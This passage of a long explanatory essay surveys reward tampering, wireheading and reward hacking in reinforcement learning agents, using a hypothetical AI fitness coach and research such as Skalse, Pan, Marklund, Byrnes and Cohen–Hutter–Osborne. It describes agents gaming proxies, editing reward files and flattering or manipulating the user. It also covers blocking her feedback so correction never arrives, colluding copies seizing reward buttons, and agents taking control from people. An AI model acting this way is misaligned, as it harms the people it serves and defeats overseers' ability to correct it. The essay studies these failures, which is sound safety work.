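If U depends only on the tracker's figures, Dewey's observation-utility maximiser won't overwrite its reward, but it has every reason to produce better figures whether or not the woman's health improves. A utility function that depends on the entire history could in principle prevent this, because the history also contains the agent's actions. It could give a low score to any history in which the coach attached the tracker to a machine. Everitt and colleagues show that a reward function based on the full history can avoid input tampering if some fixed strategy reliably does the task. However, their proof uses a function that rewards only that strategy, and a designer who already knew the right strategy could program it directly.

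### Hibbard's model-based utility

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed another way to make an agent care about the steps themselves. Hibbard was responding to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who had imagined a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent change its own observations. They argued that reinforcement learning agents would use it, as would agents whose goal is to observe a particular result. The shaking machine is a simple delusion box for the coach.

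Hibbard's agent first learns a model of its environment, including parts that it can't observe directly. It then calculates utility from the model:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here q is the learned model and z is a possible course of events inside it, such as the number of steps the woman actually took each day. P(z | h, q) is the probability of those events given the history h, and u_q(h, z) is how good those events would be. The agent still uses its observations, but as evidence about z.

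Suppose the coach's utility is the number of steps the woman actually takes, divided by 10,000. If it puts the tracker on a machine, its model includes that fact, so it can't infer anything about her steps from a reading of 60,000. It might give equal chances to 2,000 and 4,000 steps, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. If it instead coaches her and the tracker on her wrist shows 9,000, its expected utility is about 0.9. It also has a reason to keep the tracker on her wrist, because otherwise it couldn't learn which suggestions get her to walk.

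Hibbard compares this with his own concern for his dogs. He can't see them but believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he would avoid a delusion that prevented him from knowing how they were. He also gives a mathematical example, in which an agent earns utility by matching a hidden variable that it has to infer from its observations. The agent could set its own observations, but it chooses not to because doing so would make its estimates less accurate and lower its expected utility.

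Hibbard recognises that this argument has limits. He demonstrates it with examples instead of proving it for a broad class of agents. In a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything, so it would lose this reason to keep its observations accurate. Commenters on Gao's post also disagreed about how much the approach solves. One argued that model-based agents would avoid input tampering, function tampering and wireheading because they would see that none of these cleans up rubbish or achieves anything else they want. Another replied that this depends on what values the agent has actually learned, and that nothing guarantees tampering would score low under them.

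### Finding "health" in a learned model

If utility can depend on things the agent doesn't observe, a designer might as well define it by health instead of steps. Hibbard mentions a nearly identical case, a utility function that is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent has to learn its model, so the designer can't know in advance which part of the model, if any, will represent John Smith's health. Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications, such as descriptions, images and recordings, to match to structures in its model. He assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist. If the agent finds no match, it either fails or keeps learning and may find one later.

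A wrong match may be worse than no match. The fitness coach's model could contain separate parts that predict the woman's pulse tomorrow, whether she will say she feels well, and whether she will see a doctor, all of which are related to health. An agent that matched health to the last of these might discourage her from seeing a doctor, because its model would then show her as healthier.

The coach's data make a good match less likely. Everitt and colleagues note that training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent progress on a task only if some possible observation would reveal that progress. A tracker could show a faster pulse or fewer steps when the woman is ill, but an early tumour might not affect its readings for years. Even if the model represents her health, the utility function has to interpret that representation correctly. In one model, the pair of numbers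 (0.9, 0.1) might mean a 90% chance that she is healthy, while in a retrained model the same pair might mean a 90% chance that she is ill. A utility function that favoured her health under the first model would, if left unchanged, give higher scores to illness under the second.

*The Pointers Problem* presents this difficulty as a central obstacle to building AI that does what people want. People care about things such as health and friendship, which are variables in their own models of the world, and an AI may model the world differently. The woman's idea of health might include having the energy to play with her children. A model built from three wearable signals could predict those signals well without containing anything that corresponds to that energy.

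### Demski's easy and hard problems

A designer who can't locate health in the model might let the woman judge it. Abram Demski, a researcher in the theory of AI agents, draws a relevant distinction between two wireheading problems.

*Stable Pointers to Value II* restates the *easy problem*, in which we reward an agent with the output of a box containing the right utility function. A reinforcement learning agent that tries to predict and maximise this output has a reason to tamper with the box. Dewey's solution is to have the agent evaluate possible futures using the function in the box. The agent then judges any replacement for the function by its current one, as in the offer to rewrite R.

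The *hard problem* arises when nobody can write the reward function and the agent has to follow a person's judgement instead. The problem is how to make the agent want to satisfy her without giving it a reason to manipulate her into being easily satisfied. If the coach's goal is a high rating from the woman every month, it could improve her health, but it could also flatter her, hide worrying readings, or persuade her that constant tiredness is a sign of progress. Protecting the reward function's code won't prevent this, because the coach can still influence the woman's judgement.

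Dewey had a proposal for agents that don't know the right utility function. They consider many candidates and weight each by its probability given the history:

Σₕ P(h | past, a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

The coach could treat the woman's ratings as evidence about which U is right. Demski doubts that this is enough, because it isn't obvious how to set up the probabilities P(U | h). They would have to reflect, for instance, that a high rating after months of flattery is weak evidence about her health. Everitt and Hutter (2016) also attempted the hard problem in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, with agents that use reward to learn a utility function instead of pursuing reward directly. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes a related view of how minds learn, in which reward is evidence about value, much as an image on the retina is evidence about distance. On this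 view, artificially produced reward is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion.

Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that predicts what feedback the user would have given if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy, and pursues the goal that this feedback implies. A coach could predict how the woman would have rated various outcomes if it had only ever sent her neutral reminders. It would then gain nothing by flattering her, because flattery can't change what she would have said without it. But the coach might still want more information about her preferences, and Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent could try to get it by forceful interrogation.

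The shaking machine doesn't fit neatly into either of Demski's problems. He later suggested that delusion boxes also have an easy and a hard version. Model-based utility solves the easy version, in which the agent knows that the box isn't real. The hard version remains because no agent has a perfect model of the world, so any agent could be drawn into a delusion it fails to recognise.

### Turner's objection

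Turner thinks both of Demski's problems mistakenly assume that reward is, or should be, what a reinforcement learning agent is trying to get. He thinks they also treat human judgement as an external source for the agent to consult, when developers could use training to give the agent good values of its own. He similarly criticises Dewey's claim that reinforcement learners maximise reward by definition.

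His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training doesn't generally produce reward-seekers. It defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would rather receive the reward without completing the task than complete the task without the reward, whether or not anything inside it explicitly represents reward. In a note added in 2023, he limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without using a model of the world. The essay therefore doesn't cover a coach that plans with a world model, as Silver and Sutton envisage.

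Demski accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that wireheading can't be explained by saying that reinforcement learning agents seek control of their reward by definition. But he still worried that rewards can't train away the motive to control reward, because an agent that correctly understands where its rewards come from will always predict them at least as well as one that doesn't. Turner answered that an agent might acquire other values before it learns anything about its training, and that those values could persist.

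That disagreement is about what training does. Dewey's rules can't settle it because they describe two goals that an agent might have, and rewarding an agent need not give it either one. But Turner's alternative also requires developers to know which values they are trying to instil. Demski gives the example of a training programme that penalises an AI for manipulating the circuitry that delivers its reward. The programme might completely prevent that and still leave the AI free to manipulate people. A coach trained this way would leave the reward file alone but could still tell the woman whatever made her rate it highly.

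## How can an agent that pursues exactly the specified function do harm?

A coach that pursues exactly the specified function can apply its designer's formula correctly and still injure the woman who wears the tracker, because the formula gives forced exercise a higher score than coaching. The formula was a sensible choice, since more steps and more sleep usually go with better health in the situations a designer would have in mind. But the search for the highest possible score leads a capable agent to other situations, where more steps and more sleep may not go with better health.

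### Why the proxy stops tracking health

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates this with a cleaning robot. Normally, a robot that cleans more of an office also uses more bleach, so a designer might measure its success by how much bleach it uses. But a robot that tries to maximize bleach use can pour it down the drain. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target.

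*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which deals with rewards learned from people's preferences, describes the mechanism with a simple equation:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is what we care about, s is a spurious feature that raises the reward but isn't tied to q, and α measures how well the reward is aligned, from 0 to 1. For the coach, q could be walking that benefits the woman, and s could be steps that don't.

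Suppose α is 0.9. On ordinary days, q varies between 0 and 1 while s stays close to 0, so the reward rises and falls with q and seems to measure it well. But an agent that finds a way to push s to 100 gets a reward of 10 even if q drops to 0, whereas the most it can get without raising s is about 0.9. The small weight on s gives little protection, because the agent's gain is that weight multiplied by the increase in s, which can be very large.

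### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable only if raising its expected return never lowers the expected true return. They use the example of a household robot to show how easily a proxy fails this test. The robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its score is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Hackable? |
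|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |

The second proxy gives a clean attic a score of 1 and a clean bedroom and kitchen a score of 0, although the owner values the attic at 1 and the other two rooms together at 2. In the last row, the owner would rather have the kitchen clean (3) than the attic and bedroom (2.5), but the proxy scores the attic and bedroom higher because it only counts clean rooms. Leaving out a detail is safe only if the detail matters little enough compared with what remains, and a designer may not know whether it does.

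The two safe rows also depend on the robot either always cleaning a given room or never cleaning it. If the robot can act at random, it could clean the attic with a probability of 0.6. The first proxy gives this policy an expected score of 0.6, which is higher than the 0 it gives to always cleaning the kitchen. But the expected true reward is lower, at 0.6 compared with 1 for the kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two functions gives every policy the same score. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent does each thing in each situation. Wherever the two functions weight things differently, some small shift in probabilities raises one sum and lowers the other. The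 result still holds if the agent is limited to policies that already score almost as high as possible on the proxy. If the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, however, other unhackable proxies always exist.

Ranking policies by any realistic health metric gives a different order from ranking them by health itself, so nearly any such metric is hackable in this sense. But Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. A proxy can count as hackable just for undervaluing good behaviour that no agent would stumble on, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy may also never cause bad behaviour in practice, so researchers have to train agents to find out how often it does.

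### Two experiments on simulated diabetes patients

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulations. In one simulation, the agent decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes, who eats meals and wears a glucose monitor.

In this experiment, the proxy reward measured the patient's risk of an acute episode of low blood sugar. The true reward measured the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits, because a patient with little money might prefer the cheapest plan to the safest one. Agents with larger neural networks reduced the risk further than smaller ones but gave more insulin, which made their treatment more expensive overall. An emergency visit cost $1,350 and a unit of insulin cost $0.32, so the larger agents must have used more than about 4,200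 extra units for each visit they prevented. A patient with good insurance might well consider this a success because the risk was lower.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used the same kind of simulation with the roles reversed. Their true reward captured the patient's health, and their proxy prioritised reducing insulin costs. They call a reward function a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that a *base policy*, such as an existing treatment routine, encounters. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimises the proxy and gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

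| How the insulin policy was obtained | True reward, in thousands (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Training on the proxy alone | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a penalty for unusual actions | −73.4 |
| Proxy with a penalty for unusual situations and actions | −47.6 |
| Training on the true reward | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone severely harmed the simulated patients. The third row helps explain how this can happen. A policy can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each decision, so that each action looks almost the same, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

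The more successful penalty, a form of *regularisation*, therefore compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. The agent maximises

J_proxy(π) − λ√χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base)

where μ records those frequencies for a policy and χ² measures how far the two records differ. The theory suggests setting λ to σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the spread of the proxy reward under the base policy and ρ is its correlation with the true reward. With a correlation of 0.9, the square root is about 0.44, and with 0.5 it is about 0.87, so a weaker proxy needs a stronger penalty.

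With this penalty, the agent closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. In a simulated epidemic, where the proxy omitted the political cost of restrictions, the best penalty closed only about a fifth of the gap. Both figures are for the best penalty strength tested, which the researchers could identify because the true reward is known in a simulator. A designer of a real health agent would have to guess or estimate the best strength, although the method worked reasonably well across a range of strengths.

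Checking that a proxy reward correlates with the true reward isn't enough to rule out harm. Pan and colleagues found that the two usually remained strongly correlated even in the situations their trained agents encountered, although the correlation had weakened. If days with more steps are healthier under one agent, a designer can't conclude that a new agent with a higher step count would be better for the user.

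Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward, and in four of those five cases the agents' behaviour changed abruptly as the networks grew. In one traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true objective was a short commute. Smaller agents let a car merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the traffic behind the merge never had to slow down. Testing only the smaller agents would have given little warning of this change.

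### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Step counts have a more specific weakness, which is that most people who count their steps walk as a means to something else, such as being well. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that a reward function can go badly wrong if it gives even a little credit for the means.

Their smallest example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". The *common state* has a reward of 0. From there, moving leads to the *instrumental goal*, which has a reward of −1, with a small probability ε. The agent can stay there indefinitely or move on to the *terminal goal*, which has a large reward M. After that, it returns to the common state.

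Suppose the woman loves hiking in the mountains but dislikes training for it. Ordinary life is the common state, a day of hard training is the instrumental goal, and a day in the mountains is the terminal goal, worth 100. The chance to prepare for a trip comes up on one day in 100. If she always takes it, a cycle lasts 102 days on average, with 100 ordinary days, one day of training and one in the mountains. Her total is 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.97 a day.

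Now let the coach's proxy agree with her about everything except training, which it rewards with 5 instead of −1.

| Plan | Her reward per day | Proxy reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Train, go to the mountains, start again | 99/102 = 0.97 | 105/102 = 1.03 |
| Train for ever | −1 | 5 |

The coach keeps her in training and never lets her go, which is the worst result possible in this example. The proxy reward for the mountains is still 20 times that for a training day, but she can train every day and reach the mountains only rarely. Any training reward above 100/101, or about 0.99, would have led to the same result.

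Marklund and colleagues call this mistake *conflation*. Apart from changes of scale, the proxy is

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

where r is the person's true reward, V is the value of a state as a route to later reward, and β is the degree of conflation. They prove that however small β is, the proxy produces the worst result if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof covers only this example. They expect similar failures wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some unrewarding but useful states are easy to revisit, and they leave a general theorem to future work.

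Agents have made the same mistake in practice. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that played the video game Montezuma's Revenge and was trained on a reward function learned from human feedback. A player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also describe a more worrying hypothetical case, in which an AI therapist treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the therapist is rewarded for each short success, and cured patients stop coming, it gets the most reward by repeating the first exercise indefinitely.

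One remedy is to take steps out of the reward. *Precision Physical Activity Prescription via Reinforcement Learning for Functional Actions* (Lin, Miao and colleagues, 2026) treats a person's distribution of daily steps over a period as the action, and cardiometabolic risk as the outcome to improve. The method learns from existing records of step counts and biomarkers. Recommending more steps earns no extra reward unless more steps go with lower risk. However, the risk is itself estimated from measurements, so it could also be a flawed proxy.

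### Why HeartSteps can reward steps safely

HeartSteps rewards steps as an end in themselves, but it seems unlikely to hurt anyone. A simple proxy like this can work when the agent has few ways to raise it.

*Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes the first version of HeartSteps, which gave 37 healthy but sedentary adults a wrist-worn tracker and an app for 42 days. At each of five times a day, the app sent an activity suggestion with a fixed probability of 0.30. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* calls this a *microrandomised trial* because it randomises each decision instead of assigning each person to a group once. Researchers can then compare the steps people took after a suggestion with those they took when none came. They used the data to help design the learning algorithm for the second version, a 90-day trial in people with raised blood pressure.

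*Did we personalize?* (2023) includes a case study of a trial with 91 users. The algorithm's inputs included each person's app use. Because the reward was the logarithm of the number of steps taken in the next half hour, going from 200 steps to 400 counted about as much as going from 2,000 to 4,000. This favours getting an inactive person to move over getting an active person to walk further.

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* reports a randomised trial of a different but comparable program, which gives an idea of how much walking such prompts can add. The trial had 7,711 participants. In the first month, average daily steps rose from 5,606 to 6,282 in the reinforcement learning group and from 5,660 to 6,050 in the control group, an advantage of about 286 steps, which fell to about 201 in the second month. Groups given fixed or random versions of the program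 gained less than the reinforcement learning group in both months, so the learning itself seems to have helped.

The wider evidence is less consistent. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, a systematic review of apps that adapt their prompts to the moment, pooled four randomised trials and found an average gain of 534 steps a day. The 95% confidence interval ran from −79 to 1,147, so the true average effect could be zero. Among the microrandomised trials that measured steps shortly after a prompt, four found an increase and three found no change.

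These gains are modest, but people made them by walking. HeartSteps can only choose whether to send a suggestion. It can't move the tracker or force anyone to exercise, so it can raise the step count only by persuading people to walk, and they can always ignore the message. The same reward function would be dangerous in an agent that could order a machine that shakes the tracker.

Even with two actions, the proxy isn't perfect. A suggestion at noon might prompt a walk that the user would otherwise have taken at five, which would raise the half-hour count without adding any walking. Gazi and colleagues point out that too many suggestions can also burden people, who may get used to them or stop using the app. The reward is almost certainly hackable by Skalse and colleagues' standard, since HeartSteps chooses its actions with varying probabilities. But the worst it can do with those two actions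 is to make annoying, useless or badly timed suggestions.

### Gaming and ingenuity

Limiting an agent's options may keep it from finding something better than its designer had thought of. In their DeepMind post *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) put a flipped Lego brick and AlphaGo's move 37 on one spectrum and concede that there is no objective way to tell such solutions apart. The brick-stacking agent earned reward for the height of the red brick's bottom face. Turning the brick over raised that face with much less effort than stacking it, so it was a clever way to earn reward.

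The coach could produce similar surprises. Suppose it suggests that the woman adopt a dog, and she then walks 12,000 steps a day. With her usual sleep and pulse, R rises from 1.7 to 2.0. The designer may never have thought of a dog or a shaking machine. In both cases, the agent searched for a plan with a higher R and found one. We call the dog ingenious and the machine cheating because of what each does for the woman, which R doesn't measure.

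This makes it hard to block gaming without also blocking good ideas. The penalty in *Correlated Proxies* would stop the coach from using the shaking machine if the base policy never does, but it would also stop the coach from suggesting a dog if the base policy never does. Krakovna and colleagues add that a better learning algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so designers need to specify tasks more accurately as algorithms improve.

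### Would human distress correct the agent?

Silver and Sutton want agents to act freely in the world, which rules out relying on a short list of safe actions. Silver discussed an alternative on a DeepMind podcast, which Byrnes quotes in his reply. He suggested that an agent would change course as soon as it started to upset people if its overall goal were to support human well-being and it understood their signals of distress and happiness. His example was the thought experiment in which an AI covers the world in paperclips because someone asked it to make as many as possible. He didn't claim to have the answers and said an enormous amount of research remained.

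Byrnes objects that the agent could game the signals too, by forcing people to give happier signals, changing the people themselves, or exploiting the way the system measures distress. In the coach's case, suppose the designer subtracts 4 from R on any day when the woman reports distress.

| Plan | R before | R with the distress term |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Forced exercise and drugged sleep; she reports distress | 5.0 | 1.0 |
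| The same, but the agent has blocked her reports | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Tracker on a shaking machine | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The new term helps if the agent can't interfere with her reports. Forced exercise then scores lower than coaching even if the designer didn't foresee it, which is an advantage over a list of prohibited acts. But an agent that can hold a person captive could probably also stop her reports by taking her phone away. The term doesn't affect the shaking machine, because the woman may not know about it or may not mind.

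Distress is also a poor guide to some kinds of harm and benefit. A slow decline in health may cause no distress until it is too late to reverse. Exposure therapy treats obsessive compulsive disorder by exposing patients to the distressing thoughts that trigger their compulsions, so an agent that avoided all distress would never attempt it.

### Letting the user tune the metric

Silver and Sutton's written proposal has two levels. The agent optimises a combination of measured signals at the lower level, and the user's feedback adjusts that combination at the upper level, so a small amount of human data can guide a large amount of learning. If the woman says she is exhausted, for example, the reward function could give less weight to steps and more to sleep.

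Byrnes says the description is vague and he may have misread it, but he takes it to mean that the reward function contains a second, smaller learning system. This system uses the woman's feedback to set the weights on, say, 100 measurements. His main objection is that choosing among reward functions doesn't help if all of them lead to dangerous behaviour.

The coach's formula has three dimensions, and his objection holds for all of them. Let the user choose any positive weights for the three terms:

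R = w₁ × steps/10,000 + w₂ × sleep/8 − w₃ × |resting heart rate − 60|/60

Before weighting, coaching scores 0.9, 0.9 and −0.1 on the formula's three terms, while forced exercise and drugged sleep score 4.0, 1.0 and 0. The forced plan scores higher on every term, so it beats coaching whatever the weights are, and feedback that only adjusts the weights cannot fix the formula.

The neural network that Silver and Sutton suggest, however, could do more than set new weights. Because its inputs include the agent's exchanges with the user, it could learn to give a low reward for 40,000 steps in a day, or for any day on which the woman asked the agent to stop. Byrnes would answer that each such function has loopholes, and that an agent can force people to give positive feedback. Unlike the result for the three weights, which can be calculated, this is a prediction about functions that nobody has written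 yet.

Feedback also has some theoretical support. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, an agent that fully optimises the repaired proxy will do no worse by the true reward than a reference policy. That rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, but it doesn't guarantee a good result if the reference policy is poor. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, recommends that agents keep learning about the reward while they act and ask when they are unsure. For example, when King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, the genie could have asked whether he meant food too.

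If the woman approves of a day with many steps because she expects it to make her healthier, a standard learning method can wrongly infer that she values the steps themselves. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method makes this error when people compare single moves by where they lead. In the three-state example, an agent trained on the resulting reward function gets stuck at the instrumental goal. User feedback could therefore reintroduce the error it was supposed to remove, unless the learning method separates what people want from what they expect to help.

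Byrnes agrees that developers can fix today's agents by switching them off, changing the reward function and trying again, but he expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. For example, a coach that keeps the woman from pressing the "bad" button never receives the feedback that would have changed its formula.

### Short time horizons

A designer could also limit how far ahead the agent looks, for example by asking it to improve the woman's fitness over the next hour. Byrnes accepts that this might remove the motive for elaborate schemes such as taking control of people. But he objects that it also removes the ability to make good long-term plans, which was one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's agents. He mentions MONA, a technique studied by other researchers at DeepMind. They consider it dangerous for an AI to carry out effective strategies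 that people don't understand, while Silver and Sutton consider such strategies a benefit. Byrnes finds MONA too limiting and thinks, with regret, that human-level AI will probably need long-term goals.

A short horizon helps when cheating takes preparation. Suppose the coach must spend a day arranging the shaking machine, during which it does no coaching and R is 0.9, and then collects 6.7 every day. A coach that cares only about today prefers coaching, at 1.7. With a discount factor of γ, the machine becomes the better plan when

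0.9 + 6.7γ/(1 − γ) > 1.7/(1 − γ)

which is true for any γ above about 0.14. The horizon therefore has to be very short, since a coach that gives tomorrow even a fifth of today's weight will order the machine. And if the machine is already in the house, a coach that cares only about today will use it.

A fitness app may be able to do without long-term plans, as the half-hour window in HeartSteps suggests, but some good advice helps only later. A coach judged on today's steps has no reason to recommend a rest day for a sore knee, even if resting now would let the woman walk comfortably for the rest of the month. Such delayed benefits are a reason to include an estimate of later benefit in the reward, as HeartSteps does, even though that program only decides whether to send a message.

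## Can an agent that wants only reward produce good outcomes?

The coach's formula has loopholes because software computes the reward from readings, and nobody checks whether the woman is better off. If a person checks the results and then decides the reward, an agent that wants only reward has a reason to do good work. The overseer who could impose a reward of −10 gave the reward-seeking coach such a reason. How well this works depends on what people can check and whether they keep control of the reward.

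### A button on the wall

Byrnes describes the simplest version in *Reward button alignment*. The designer connects the reward function to a physical button, presses it a few times so the agent comes to want more presses, then offers further presses in exchange for work. He compares this to getting someone addicted to a drug that only one supplier can make.

His main example is a business. The owner gives the agent an account holding $100,000 and promises to press the button if he can later withdraw $1 billion from it. After the withdrawal, he waits a year before pressing the button, while lawyers and accountants look for law-breaking or any other "funny business". He alone decides what counts, so the agent has reason to ask him beforehand. He doesn't need to understand the business. In the comments on his reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes says that people can tell an umbrella keeps them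 dry without knowing how umbrellas are made.

The woman with the tracker could similarly drop the formula and press a reward button once, after six months, if her doctor finds her fitter. The shaking machine would then earn the coach no reward, because the doctor examines her and not her step count.

For an agent that wants only reward to produce good outcomes, several conditions have to hold. Any other source of reward, such as a bonus for curiosity, must be much weaker than the button, or the agent will pursue that instead. The agent must trust the person to deliver the reward, which takes a record of kept promises. The person must be able to tell, at least eventually, whether the work succeeded. And the agent must have no easier way to get the button pressed, such as stealing it or threatening its owner.

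The agent must also be able to work towards rare and distant rewards. With the coach's discount factor of 0.9 a day, a press after 180 days is worth 0.9¹⁸⁰, or less than a hundred-millionth of a press today, so the coach would ignore it. With a discount factor of 0.999, the press keeps about 84% of its value. Careful checking therefore conflicts with keeping an agent safe by giving it a short horizon. Byrnes expects developers to build agents that can handle rare rewards, because he thinks anything approaching human-level AI will need this ability.

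His agent wants the button pressed, which is not the same as wanting reward. He points out that a person who wants to eat when hungry doesn't necessarily want the reward signal that eating produces in the brain. The arrangement would work equally well on an agent that wants a high stored reward, but its owner would have to guard the wire and the reward file as well as the button.

Byrnes also quotes a more elaborate scheme from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The operators give the AI secret number sequences, which serve as reward tokens, at a steady rate and can destroy the remaining ones if it tries to seize them. The first token gives the AI 99% of its maximum possible utility, the second gives it 99% of the remainder, and so on. Suppose cooperation carries a 1% risk of losing each token, while rebellion carries a 2% risk of losing the first and then secures all the others.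 If each token's value is fixed in advance, the AI expects 0.99 of its maximum utility from cooperating and 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01, or about 0.98, from rebelling. It therefore cooperates, even though rebellion would bring it an endless supply of tokens.

Bostrom saw that the AI might doubt whether its operators would keep rewarding it, and might therefore decide that rebellion was worth the risk. Byrnes adds that nobody knows how to give an AI this kind of utility function. Developers could still train an AI to want the tokens, but he considers the tokens only marginally better than a button on a wall.

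### Where the arrangement fails

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares a reward-motivated AI to a hungry dog. Hunger makes a dog more willing to do what its trainer asks, as long as that is the best way to get food. It makes the dog less helpful when the trainer can't see what it is doing, or when someone has spilled a bag of food nearby. A reward button likewise fails to keep an AI helpful when its overseers can't see what it is doing, or when it has an easier way to get reward.

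The first is work that people can't judge. Byrnes's example is research on how to make AI safe. Experts have disagreed for years about which proposals would work, and an agent that wants the button pressed will look for the most convincing proposal, which may not work. He considers having two copies of the agent argue for and against a plan, and pressing the button for the more persuasive one. But both copies would gain from controlling the buttons, so he expects them to cooperate to get control. In the coach's case, a doctor can measure fitness after six months but can't tell whether the coaching has prevented an illness that would have appeared in twenty years.

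A reader of Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton thought this problem would affect ordinary work too. The reader argued that people would press the button for plausible plans that flattered them, and that automation would lose most of its value if humans had to grade everything. Byrnes answered that people could wait until a plan had visibly worked, or undo the changes from a press they regretted. In the business example, the agent does all the work and the owner only checks the outcome. The reader also thought that in many fields, including safety research, checking a solution is much easier than finding one, and the two did not settle that point.

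The second failure comes when the agent can take control of the button. It might then force people to press it, drug them so that they want to, or build a robot to do it. Byrnes thinks it would probably also want to get rid of anyone who could interfere. He concedes that an AI able to earn $1 billion on its own could perhaps already take control of the button, in which case the owner should start with something smaller, such as a successful app. He calls the whole idea "a terrible plan". Good security would delay this failure but not prevent it.

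### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would fail in this second way even if its designers meant it to learn a better goal. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the state of the world is. A camera points at the display, and software reads the number from the camera's image and gives it to the agent as reward. The agent must learn from experience what determines its reward.

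Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses, that the reward is the number on the box and that it is the number the camera sees. While the camera has a clear view of the box, both hypotheses predict the same reward, so no amount of ordinary experience can favour either. Cohen and colleagues call this a "fundamental ambiguity" in the agent's data about its goal.

The agent can test the two hypotheses with an experiment. When the box shows 0.6, it holds a piece of paper showing a 1 in front of the camera. The first hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the second a reward of 1. The reward is 1, because the camera determines it, so the agent's best plan is now to keep a 1 in front of the camera. People might take the paper away, so the agent has a reason to stop them. It could always use a little more energy to make the arrangement safer, but people need energy too, for instance to grow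 food. Cohen and Hutter conclude in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

The argument relies on several assumptions.

| Assumption | What it means for the coach |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | It considers that the reward might depend only on the number in the file |
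| It understands the costs and benefits of experiments and acts accordingly | It will try editing the file if that seems worth the cost |
| It has no strong bias towards the goal its designers intended | Training has not made it nearly certain that only R matters |
| The experiment is cheap under either hypothesis | One day of neglected coaching loses little |
| With enough possible actions, some way to intervene probably exists | It can find a way into the file |
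| An advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker one in a contest it can win | It can keep the woman and the developers from undoing the change |

Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that the assumption about possible actions fails for a simple AI with a restricted set of actions. HeartSteps is an example, since it can only choose whether to send a suggestion.

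The assumption about bias seems the weakest, and we can use the coach's numbers to estimate how strong a bias toward R would have to be to prevent the experiment. If the coach spends a day editing the file and R turns out to be what counts, it gets 0.9 instead of 1.7, a loss of 0.8. If the file is what counts, it can collect 1,000 every day, for a return of 10,000 instead of 17. The experiment is then worthwhile even if the coach assigns a probability of only about 1 in 12,500 to the file being what counts. If the software rejects any reward above 2, however, the coach can gain at most 20 − 17 = 3, and the probability has to be about 21%. A much weaker bias could then be enough to prevent the experiment.

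This calculation still assumes that the agent treats its goal as an open question about where reward comes from. Turner denies that training generally produces such agents. Byrnes similarly points out that people can know how rewarding an addictive drug would be and still refuse to try it, because they judge the plan by what they want now. An agent that had come to care about the woman's walking could likewise understand the file and leave it alone. Some critics add that evolution "rewarded" our ancestors for having offspring without making us want as many children as possible. Cohen discusses both objections in the Hear This Idea episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

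These objections are about which goal the agent ends up with. If the agent already wants a high stored reward, the third assumption is unnecessary. If it also knows how its software works, the experiment is unnecessary too. It is still uncertain whether the agent can reach the reward and keep it against opposition. Cohen and colleagues examine possible remedies, including giving the agent a short horizon, having it imitate people, and making it risk-averse, but they have reservations about each.

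### Does wireheading itself harm anyone?

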